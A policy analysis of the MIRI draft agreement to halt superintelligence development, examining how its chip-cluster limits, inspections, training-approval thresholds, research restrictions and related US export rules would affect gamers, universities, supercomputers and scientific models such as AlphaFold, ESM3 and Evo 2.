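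The MIRI draft limits the number of cards in one place, which treats ordinary players better than export controls do. A player in Shanghai who wants a fast card may have to buy a slower version under export controls, but could keep a full-speed one under the draft's cluster limit. Modified cards would still be a problem, because inspectors who relied on the manufacturer's specifications would undercount their memory. IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with larger memory chips.

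### Buying, selling and discarding a card

The cluster limit mainly protects people who already own a few cards. Other articles of the draft apply to individual AI chips, with no minimum size. Read literally, they would require the authorities to track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. If a gaming card counts as an AI chip, it could then never lawfully go from the factory to a home computer.

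Second-hand sales would also be awkward. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. Owners could not destroy a broken chip without supervision or resell its parts without permission. These rules make sense for a data centre with thousands of H100s, but they would be unreasonable for someone replacing a faulty graphics card at home.

They also conflict with the provision that lets people keep small sets of chips unmonitored, and with the commentary, in which Scher and colleagues speak only of "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. At its faster speed, a single RTX 5090 falls below that level and an order of three exceeds it. The drafters could remove most of the conflict by writing that minimum into the articles themselves. Buyers of one or two cards would then notice nothing, while a studio ordering ten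 would appear in a sales record. (Some proposals would go further and have chips report their own location, which raises separate questions of privacy.)

People in countries that stayed outside the agreement would face much tighter limits. The draft sets a presumption against selling them any AI chips. It also requires authorisation for sales of other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in most current phones and computers. Ordinary electronics could therefore become harder to buy for people who had no say in their government's refusal to sign.

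### Limits on chip production and design

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of chip factories to have "relatively small spillover effects" on other products. Some of the same manufacturing processes also make smartphone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the two apart because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special components for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that AI models use in their calculations. This argument is convincing for phones but less so for gaming cards, because an RTX 5090 has 680 of these matrix units but uses a different type of memory. Inspectors would therefore need a clearer rule for gaming cards than for any other class of product.

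The draft would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow owners to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would prevent a country from stockpiling chips, then leaving the agreement and racing to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rejected a complete ban on production because the chips have valuable permitted uses.

A cap on AI chips might help people who buy other electronics. Fortune (2026) reports that AI chips often share production lines with other chips and earn more money, so manufacturers divert capacity to them, which causes shortages and raises prices elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and games consoles. If manufacturers could sell fewer AI chips, some of that capacity would probably return to consumer products. Gamers would lose this benefit if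 their cards counted towards the cap, because manufacturers would have reason to use their limited allowance on the more profitable data-centre chips. Manufacturers might also build fewer new factories if sales of their most profitable product could no longer grow.

Restrictions on design would last longer. The draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, since efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions might extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if it threatened verification. People could keep their current cards but might never be able to buy the next generation.

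It would be difficult to stop gaming cards from improving at AI while letting their graphics improve. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, both ordinary graphics arithmetic and 16-bit AI arithmetic became about 2.9 times as fast. Games also increasingly depend on the cards' AI hardware, for instance to sharpen images and compress surface textures. In one NVIDIA demonstration, neural networks cut the memory needed for materials from 1,110 to 333 megabytes. A manufacturer could try to sell cards with faster graphics and frozen AI performance, as NVIDIA partly did for China, but games that use AI to draw their images would benefit less from these cards.

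## Cloud services, university clusters and supercomputers

Many scientists who need powerful chips share a university cluster, apply for time on a national supercomputer or rent capacity from a cloud company. These machines often exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so under the MIRI draft their operators would have to declare them and admit inspectors, even if nobody used them to build advanced AI.

### How much computing academics have now

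*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked academics which GPUs they could use, how many at once and for how long. A typical respondent could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to a summary in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The survey targeted AI researchers, so it is a poor guide to the computing resources that chemists or historians have.

If those four GPUs are A100s, the data-centre chip that NVIDIA sold before the H100, they would take about six months at half their maximum speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's approval threshold. Few academics would therefore need approval for a run on the chips they have now, but the rules for shared machines would affect many more.

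*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, describes researchers who test a method on their own single GPU and then move to a handful of shared university servers with eight A100s each. If the chips have 80 GB of memory each, three such servers would form a covered cluster, because 17 chips are enough to exceed the draft's memory limit, even though their combined speed is only a third of what is permitted. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, mostly A100s. At that ratio, a cluster with 50 active users would have about 18 GPUs, which could be enough to exceed the memory limit.

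Some of these users work in fields far from AI. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system, split between Graz and Krems, for scholars who want software that can read handwritten documents or classify images. If the two sites run jobs together, the MIRI draft would count them as one cluster.

Researchers already face queues and paperwork. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters, of which twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal and ten admit only particular research groups. A participant in the US workshop said that sharing is hardest just before conference deadlines, when a group could lose its place because of a two-week delay. Access is also uneven. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about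 71% of the users of national computing resources. A small college with its own cluster would have to satisfy the same inspectors as a large university, with fewer staff.

### What a declared facility would have to accept

The MIRI draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, whatever the machine computes. Fourteen of the German clusters rank among the world's 500 fastest computers and would clearly count, although only five of them are built mainly around GPUs. Smaller machines without GPUs are harder to classify because the draft does not define a supercomputer. Inspectors would have to apply the general test that Scher and colleagues propose to these machines, which is whether their chips can train or run AI.

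The operator's government would register the machine's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could work on site continuously, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could require the operator to declare what each chip is doing, then rerun some jobs to check the declarations.

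This would be easier for a company that runs a few large AI services than for a university, where hundreds of people may submit programs they wrote themselves. If inspectors could not tell whether a machine was doing prohibited work, the operator would have to switch it off until they could, so a university might temporarily lose its cluster without having broken any rule. The draft offers facilities that matter for national security less physical inspection and more automated checks, so a weapons laboratory could have fewer foreign inspectors on site than a physics department.

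Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but a university's 200 H100s would probably have to move to a secure site, as the rendering studio's cards would. Researchers who already log in from their offices might hardly notice, but a laboratory that feeds data straight from a microscope into its cluster would have to send that data over a network instead. The move might also separate GPUs from the ordinary processors beside them, since the draft asks governments to avoid housing the two together. Scher and colleagues concede that this separation might cause more inconvenience than it saves. They also think relocation could become unnecessary once chips can report securely on their own use. They expect this technology to take two to five years to develop, plus time to install.

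Routine repairs would be slower too. A computing centre normally sends a faulty GPU back to the manufacturer and receives a replacement. The 14-day notice period would apply to each shipment, so centres would have reason to keep more spare chips on site.

A researcher who rents eight H100s from a cloud provider would work under inspection because the data centre as a whole exceeds the limit, while a colleague with eight H100s in a private laboratory would not.

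### Approval for a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Suppose a university group wants to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on about a trillion words or word fragments, including some hospital notes. This takes roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 18 days on 64 H100s at half their maximum speed. The run is five times the approval threshold and a twentieth of the level at which the draft bans training. The group would have to go through these steps:

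1. It gives its government all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the computation, and the government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body.
2. The body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the facility or through a secure connection. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access.
3. The body approves a set of small changes that the group may make during training.
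4. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. Each must consent in writing before training starts.
5. During the run the body may monitor progress and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one.

The article on training sets no deadline for any of this, and either country's inspectors may withhold consent or demand changes. A group in Canada or Kenya could therefore lose a project because of a dispute between the United States and China.

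The hospital notes are a separate problem. To protect confidential data, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a log of who views it and forbids inspectors from removing any. But the hospital may have shared its notes on the condition that nobody outside the group reads them. The group would then have to renegotiate or leave the notes out.

The approved list would be especially restrictive for universities, which often train models to test new methods. The group could try a new method only in smaller runs, and only if the rules on research allowed it. Training also goes wrong in unexpected ways. If the group needed a fix outside the agreed set of changes, it would presumably have to stop and ask for permission, leaving 64 expensive chips idle.

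The body could also pause a whole class of training runs after seeing worrying behaviour in one of them, so another laboratory's result might halt this group's work. If the project counted as medical technology, the group might benefit from a presumption of approval, but it is unclear whether this would bind the American and Chinese inspectors.

Suppose the group settles for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The run uses about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the threshold, so the group can skip all of these steps. It would take a little over three days on the 64 H100s, and inspectors would still monitor the machine to confirm that the run was as small as the group claimed. On 16 H100s it would take about 13 days, with no monitoring.

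A group could need approval even for small runs if it does many of them. Before training a model, researchers usually try different settings on smaller versions, and the draft counts a "large-scale" search of this kind as a training run. Twenty trials of 6 × 10^20 FLOP each add up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the search might need approval even though no single trial comes close to the threshold. The drafters could prevent confusion by stating when trials count together.

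### Limits on bandwidth, speed and precision

Inspectors might find it easier to limit what chips can do than to examine every job. The draft would let the Coalition Technical Body restrict the connections between chips, as well as each chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference, so chips joined by slow cables could still run a chatbot but not efficiently train a new one.

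Scher and colleagues do not work out how this would affect scientific simulations. The table lists the likely effects, inferred from how such programs usually divide their work.

| Limit | Simulations it would slow most | Simulations it would mostly spare |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between chips | Weather, climate and large fluid-flow models | Testing many drug molecules separately |
| Speed of arithmetic | Detailed quantum chemistry | Weather and fluid-flow models |
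| Speed of reading memory | Weather and fluid-flow models | Detailed quantum chemistry |
| Precision, with 64-bit arithmetic left free | Programs that borrow the chips' AI hardware | Most traditional simulations |

A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each chip some of them. Wind and heat move between blocks, so the chips must exchange results after every short step of simulated time. With slow connections, they would spend much of their time waiting for data. A chemist testing a million molecules against a protein can divide the molecules among the chips, which then hardly need to communicate.

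Limits on arithmetic speed and memory speed affect different programs. Weather and fluid-flow models do only a few calculations with each number they fetch, so memory speed is usually their bottleneck. Detailed quantum chemistry multiplies large tables of numbers and reuses each number many times, so it depends more on arithmetic speed. A regulator could therefore spare weather forecasters by capping arithmetic speed alone, but this would slow the chemists' calculations.

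Blocking low-precision arithmetic would do the least damage to science. Developers generally train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because small errors do not matter much. Many simulations use 64 bits, since rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so a lock that allowed only 64-bit arithmetic would make AI training roughly fifteen times slower without slowing those simulations. Regulators could also permit the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which many molecular simulations use and which is about as fast as its 64-bit arithmetic.

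The lock would still harm some scientists, because certain programs save time by doing a rough calculation at low precision and then correcting it, and some forecasters now use AI models instead of traditional simulations. The lock would also have to resist tampering by the owner. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and a lock might have the same weakness.

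### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to rationing AI chips worldwide in January 2025, when the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let 18 allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions and kept the chips from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It capped the total computing power of each of the dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel and Poland, and companies without special authorisation had to compete for a share. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) compares the treatment of these countries to wartime rationing.

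A company with that authorisation could get more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for its whole country if it met security and reporting conditions. The rule also limited where the largest American cloud companies could build. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), those with worldwide authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere.

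The security argument for the rule was that hostile governments and criminals could use advanced AI for cyberattacks and repression, and that chips sold to a third country might reach them. Caps would limit how many chips could be diverted this way, while the conditions rewarded companies that protected their equipment. The main objection was that the rule penalised friendly countries for a risk that came mostly from others. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that companies based in the middle group of countries faced a significant disadvantage.

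The rule would mostly have spared universities because it exempted small orders, up to a yearly total per recipient equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. An AI prohibition could not copy that exemption, because 1,700 H100s running at half speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how the caps would have worked. The department formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

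### Identity checks and rented chips

Export rules restrict the sale of chips, but a company that cannot buy them may be able to rent them abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when the administration changed a year later. Customer checks have since spread through other measures, such as a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register that requires Chinese recipients of certain chips to screen for unauthorised remote users.

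The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over foreign access to controlled chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), called the present gap a loophole for "foreign bad actors". The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. Several lawmakers wanted to attach this and similar proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

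On November 16, without waiting for them, the Commerce Department released a rule on supplying chips to data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It was due to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and the rule can apply to chips installed before it existed. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre will not provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

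Lawyers have questioned the rule's legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported the bill apparently because it thought it lacked the power to make such a rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises the department's claim that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way had been illegal since 2023, which would retroactively put firms that relied on the old guidance in breach.

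A university laboratory abroad might have to fill in the same forms as a Chinese AI developer, even though the rule concerns companies and few academics rent close to 758 H100s, because data centre operators have to ask about ownership before they know which customers are exempt. The checks under the MIRI draft would go much further, because inspectors would need to know what customers were computing as well as who they were.

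## Scientific models caught by a training limit

A training threshold is a number of operations, so it applies to a model of proteins or the weather just as it does to a chatbot. Most scientific models fall below the thresholds in the MIRI draft, but two of the largest biology models exceed the threshold for its outright ban. Written exceptions could allow such models, but they would not help scientists who rely on methods from general AI research if the ban stopped anyone from inventing those methods.

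### Which models exceed the limits

Many developers of scientific models do not publish the total number of operations used in training, but outsiders can estimate it. For models trained on sequences such as text, DNA or proteins, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word fragment, DNA letter or amino acid). For other models, multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and the training time gives an upper limit.

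| Model | Subject | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | Proteins | About 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million | Proteins | 1.6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | Weather | 1 to 2 × 10^22 | Approval |
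| Meditron, 70 billion | Medical text | 2 × 10^22 (post-training) | Approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Ban |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban |

The first three estimates come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), and the ESM3 total from *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). The others are calculated from what the developers reported. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. It trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 32 newer chips for about four weeks, and the range in the table assumes the chips ran at between half and full speed. Meditron's developers adapted an existing language model using 48 billion tokens of mostly medical text. The Arc Institute trained the largest version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion DNA letters.

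*The Case for ESM3* attributes the total of 1.07 × 10^24 to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and lists 771 billion tokens of training data. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size. The total fits the 98-billion-parameter version if its developers went through the data a little more than twice. The small version is the one academics can download for free, and a laboratory could probably train its equivalent without approval.

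ESM3 exceeds the ban's training limit by only 7%, so a slightly different way of counting could put it under the limit. Neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 reaches ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP or Aguirre's cap of 10^27. Miotti's treaty would probably cover both. It also forbids possession, so laboratories might have to delete their copies.

More models would reach a fixed limit over time. According to Epoch AI, the training computation for leading protein language models, such as ESM3, has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half years. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, it has grown about 2.2-fold a year, with a wide uncertainty range (1.1 to 7.4), and the same increase would take nearly six years.

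### Exceptions for medicine, climate and other uses

A *carve-out* is a written exception for a permitted use. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed text, the Coalition Technical Body could grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The United States or China could veto any carve-out. A carve-out could permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that the body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

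Climate modelling and materials science are not on that list. The draft mentions them only in its article on research, which permits work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A climate scientist could therefore study new forecasting methods freely. But to do a very large training run, the scientist would have to persuade the Director-General that it was safe, while a company training a self-driving car could cite a named exception.

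The draft does not say what an applicant must prove, how long a decision may take or whether anyone can appeal. Its other articles suggest that a laboratory would have to show that its model served a defined application and would not improve general abilities, and to hand over its code and data for inspection. It would also have to use approved techniques, because the draft does not exempt carve-outs from that rule. Evo 2 uses an architecture called StripedHyena 2, whose predecessor first appeared in language models. Even with an exception for genetics, Evo 2 would not have been allowed unless the authorities had approved the new architecture.

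The largest biology models are also the hardest to classify by purpose. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in a "general-purpose" category alongside leading language models, because they can do many biological tasks. Neither can hold a conversation or plan a project, so they are not general in the sense that worries supporters of a ban. But a Director-General might still refuse to call them safe, because someone could use them to design a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a precedent for treating biology more strictly: the 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

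The draft also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. A laboratory could not train the largest ESM3 model on newly discovered proteins if this took more than about a tenth of the model's original training computation. With approval, however, it could train a new model from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP. The drafters set the lower limit because powerful general models were already in circulation, a reason that hardly applies to a model trained only on proteins. They could exempt such models with little risk to the ban, but the clause on carve-outs does not mention the post-training limit.

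### Methods that other sciences borrow

A carve-out can help a laboratory that has a design and needs permission to train it. It is no help if the laboratory needs a general method that nobody was allowed to develop. Protein-structure prediction, for example, borrowed from research on language in several steps:

1. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer to translate text. Its main mechanism, called attention, lets a model relate each word in a passage to every other word.
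2. In 2018, another Google team trained a transformer by hiding words and making it predict them from the words on both sides. This exercise, masked language modelling, needs no human labels.
3. Researchers applied the exercise to proteins, treating each amino acid like a word. *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card* (2024) describes how ESM2's training selected about 15% of the positions in each chain and hid or changed most of them.
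4. Amino acids that are far apart in a chain can touch once the protein folds, and they tend to evolve together. By learning to fill the gaps, the models therefore also learned about the protein's shape.
5. AlphaFold 2's developers used attention in a different way. Their model compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, and its transformer blocks repeatedly refine the comparison before it predicts a structure.

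Developers of biological models have continued to borrow from language models. ESM3's developers adopted later refinements, including a better way to represent the order of a sequence, because these made training more stable and improved the results. *ProtModernBERT* is named after ModernBERT, an efficient text model. Maddison's *Large Genomics Models*, from a University of Toronto course on drug discovery, introduces models of DNA by first explaining how developers train large language models.

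If the MIRI draft had been in force in 2017, its training limits would not have stopped the transformer, which needed very little computation. Its research limits probably would have, because they cover methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for general AI. An exception for medicine would then have let AlphaFold's developers train a model, but without the transformer, one of AlphaFold's main components.

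Biologists might have found another route if AI research had not produced attention. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, performed well with networks of a kind developed for recognising images, and biologists could eventually have invented something like attention themselves. A ban that began today would also leave existing methods in use, so science would lose only future methods, and one famous success is a poor basis for estimating how many. But attention helped both biologists and people building general AI because it works on almost any sequence. The drafters' hope of negligible damage outside AI is therefore plausible for a ban of a few years but much less so for one that lasts decades.

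### What AI has done for science so far

AlphaFold 2 provides some of the best evidence that AI has changed what scientists study. Before its release, only 8% of about 570,000 well-documented proteins had an experimentally determined structure. For the other 92%, its predictions were new information. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research on the two groups before and after 2021, and found that basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the rest. Some of this relative increase may be effort shifted from one group to the other rather than additional research.

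Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early drug research after three years, though their data were noisy and companies do not publish many of their experiments. Scientists also continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate. Both results can be true if the most active researchers were the quickest to adopt the tool, in which case AlphaFold 2 did not cause all of the difference.

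Larger studies of AI in science mostly compare people who use it with people who do not. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations, but AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to researchers using AI where data are already plentiful.

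AlphaFold 2 seems to have had the opposite effect. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. Both findings could be right, because AlphaFold 2 supplied data for proteins that had none.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found that, in a sample of over a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing models did best at combining established ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted models did better at introducing new concepts. This suggests that access to finished models would preserve only some of the benefit.

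The evidence on large language models mostly concerns writing and the number of papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared adopters with similar researchers before and after they began using these tools. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal publication, 52.9% more on its biology counterpart and 59.8% more on a social-science site. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and researchers may adopt the tools when they already have more to write.

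*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that avoids that problem, but the effect was very small. In 2024, the researchers sent feedback from a language model on about half of 31,020 papers to their authors. Authors who were sent it posted 12.55% more revisions within a month, but this was only 0.005 extra revisions per paper because few authors revised at all. Many recipients may never have opened the feedback, and models have improved greatly since.

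*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025. Some favourite words changed, but most trends that began before 2023 continued. An apparent narrowing of topics in biology and medicine was largely due to standard legal and publishing text that journals had added. The study measured vocabulary, structure and collaboration, so it could have missed an important discovery described in ordinary language.

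None of these studies separates the benefit of specialised models from that of general ones, but *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often scientists used each type. From half a million papers that cited a large pretrained model, it identified those that used or adapted one. Image models accounted for 62% of this use, language models for 25% and biology models for 4.5%. By 2024 the share of language models had reached 29%. Most image models recognise objects or patterns in pictures from any field, so they are neither specific to one science nor a likely route to superintelligence.

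The clearest evidence that AI has changed research comes from a specialised model, AlphaFold 2, whose final training run was below even the approval threshold. Language models have more users, but there is less evidence that they have led to discoveries. Under the MIRI draft, scientists could keep using existing language models. Any gains from more capable future models would count as forgone benefits, not as a collateral restriction.

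### Whether existing and small models are enough

Supporters of a ban can reply that scientists would keep today's models and could still train most of the new ones they need. Much of the evidence supports them. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. A billion-parameter model would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. The adopted models were also old, on average 3.3 years in chemistry and 6.0 in physics, so many researchers would not notice for years that new ones had stopped appearing. Since 2019, 78% of the models adopted have been downloadable, so scientists could keep their copies.

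Reusing a model can take very little computation. *C3P* (2026), which models how bacteria control their genes, used the small ESM2 to process 26 million proteins. This took 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the approval threshold, and was inference, which the draft does not limit. In one test, finding genes that bacteria switch on together, a specialised model with 149 million parameters did as well as a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion, within the margin of error.

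The reply is weaker for laboratories at the forefront of their fields. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a 2026 podcast, reports that the ESM developers found their models captured protein structure and function predictably better as computation increased. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using models ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. This does not prove that the larger models produced better science, since well-funded laboratories can more easily afford both large models and good experiments. But the citation data end in 2024, when scientists were beginning to use large language models much more, so the results may understate the harm a ban would do now.

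Scientists also need to retrain models as new data arrive. A weather service that retrained a GraphCast-sized model every year would probably need American and Chinese approval each time, even if it had not changed the design. The drafters could avoid this by letting one approval cover repeat runs of the same design and size.

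## Drawing a legal line around prohibited research

Inspectors can check a training limit by counting operations. Research has no comparable unit, so a law that restricts it has to describe in words which ideas people may work on. *Restricted research* is either monitored ("controlled") or forbidden ("prohibited") under a prohibition. The MIRI draft is intended to restrict only work that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or make violations of the agreement harder to detect. Someone has to decide which work meets that description, often before the researchers know what they will find.

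### The four restricted categories

The draft by Scher and colleagues lists four kinds of restricted research:

1. better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
2. methods of distributed training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the computing limits;
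3. advances in making AI-related chips or their components;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two categories on chips set no minimum improvement, so a design that cut a chip's electricity use by 1% would count. The category on training does set a minimum, but it uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving numbers. The drafters' commentary describes a wider ban, which would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better methods for running finished models. A technique that cut training costs by 5% would probably be legal under the article but illegal under the commentary.

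The draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models", a term that includes data preparation and excludes prompting, or wording instructions to a model. But the article on research never uses the term, so it is unclear whether studying better prompts would be prohibited. The ban could also extend beyond machine learning, because the drafters want to be able to add other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refinement to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

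### Who decides, and how quickly the rules can change

A section of the Coalition Technical Body called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Every party to the agreement would have a representative there. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research altogether, along with funding, hosting or supervising it. (The draft also forbids publishing and teaching it, which raises further questions about free speech.)

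The draft gives no test to separate the two classes, so even a researcher who knows that a project falls into one of the four categories would not know whether to expect an inspection or a criminal charge.

The division could redraw the boundaries when conditions change, or when a researcher, organisation or government asks. The American and Chinese vetoes would also apply to these boundaries, as would the Director-General's thirty-day emergency power over the computing limits. A doctoral student could lose a thesis topic overnight through an emergency change, which the draft does not require anyone to announce publicly. The draft also does not stop the Director-General from declaring the same emergency again on the thirty-first day.

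One argument for this speed is that another advance as large as the transformer could spread around the world in days, long before a normal consultation ended. But punishment need not be as fast. An emergency order could require researchers to pause their work and keep their results to themselves, with criminal penalties applying only after the Executive Council had confirmed the change and governments had published it.

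### Four possible lines and six hard cases

Lawmakers could define forbidden research by its purpose, its expected effect, its technique or the computation it uses. The MIRI draft mixes these. To compare them, suppose that each were the only rule:

- **Purpose:** the law restricts work whose authors aim to improve general-purpose AI, evade the controls or build better AI chips.
- **Expected effect:** the law restricts work likely to improve general-purpose AI greatly, make it much cheaper to train or weaken inspections.
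- **Technique:** the law restricts work on listed subjects, here optimisers, attention, distributed training and AI processors.
- **Computation:** the law restricts experiments that use more than 10^21 FLOP.

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The table shows how each rule would probably treat six projects.

| Project | Purpose | Expected effect | Technique | Computation |
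|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser invented for weather models | Allowed | Unknown until tested on other models | Restricted | Restricted at full scale |
| Faster but mathematically equivalent attention routine | Depends on the intended use | Probably allowed | Restricted | Allowed |
| Hospitals training jointly without sharing records | Allowed | Depends on whether the method works for large models | Restricted | Allowed |
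| Low-power phone chip | Allowed | Probably allowed | Restricted | Allowed |
| Theorem in learning theory | Usually allowed | Unknown, perhaps for years | Depends on the list | Allowed |
| Safety study that also raises capability | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted if it changes a listed method | Depends on its size |

A test based on purpose is the easiest for an honest researcher to apply, and it protects most of these projects. But methods invented for one purpose can be used for another. An optimiser that trains weather models in half the time may do the same for language models, and anyone could then use it. Companies could also pass the test by describing general research as medical. And the test would restrict some harmless work, such as a student's pursuit of a hopeless idea for building superintelligence.

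A test based on expected effect comes closest to what supporters of a ban care about, but it requires a prediction. Nobody would know whether the weather optimiser helped language models until someone tried it on one, and that experiment might be restricted. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult, and leaves open where the boundary should lie. Prediction is especially hard in learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from examples, where a theorem might have no practical use for a decade and then lead to a much cheaper way to train models.

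An effect test would also restrict safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop, did much to turn language models into popular chatbots. The draft allows exceptions for "safety evaluations", but only from its training limits. Its article on research has no exception for safety work, even though the drafters want the halt to last until such work succeeds. They could add one, but then developers would have a reason to label capability research as safety research.

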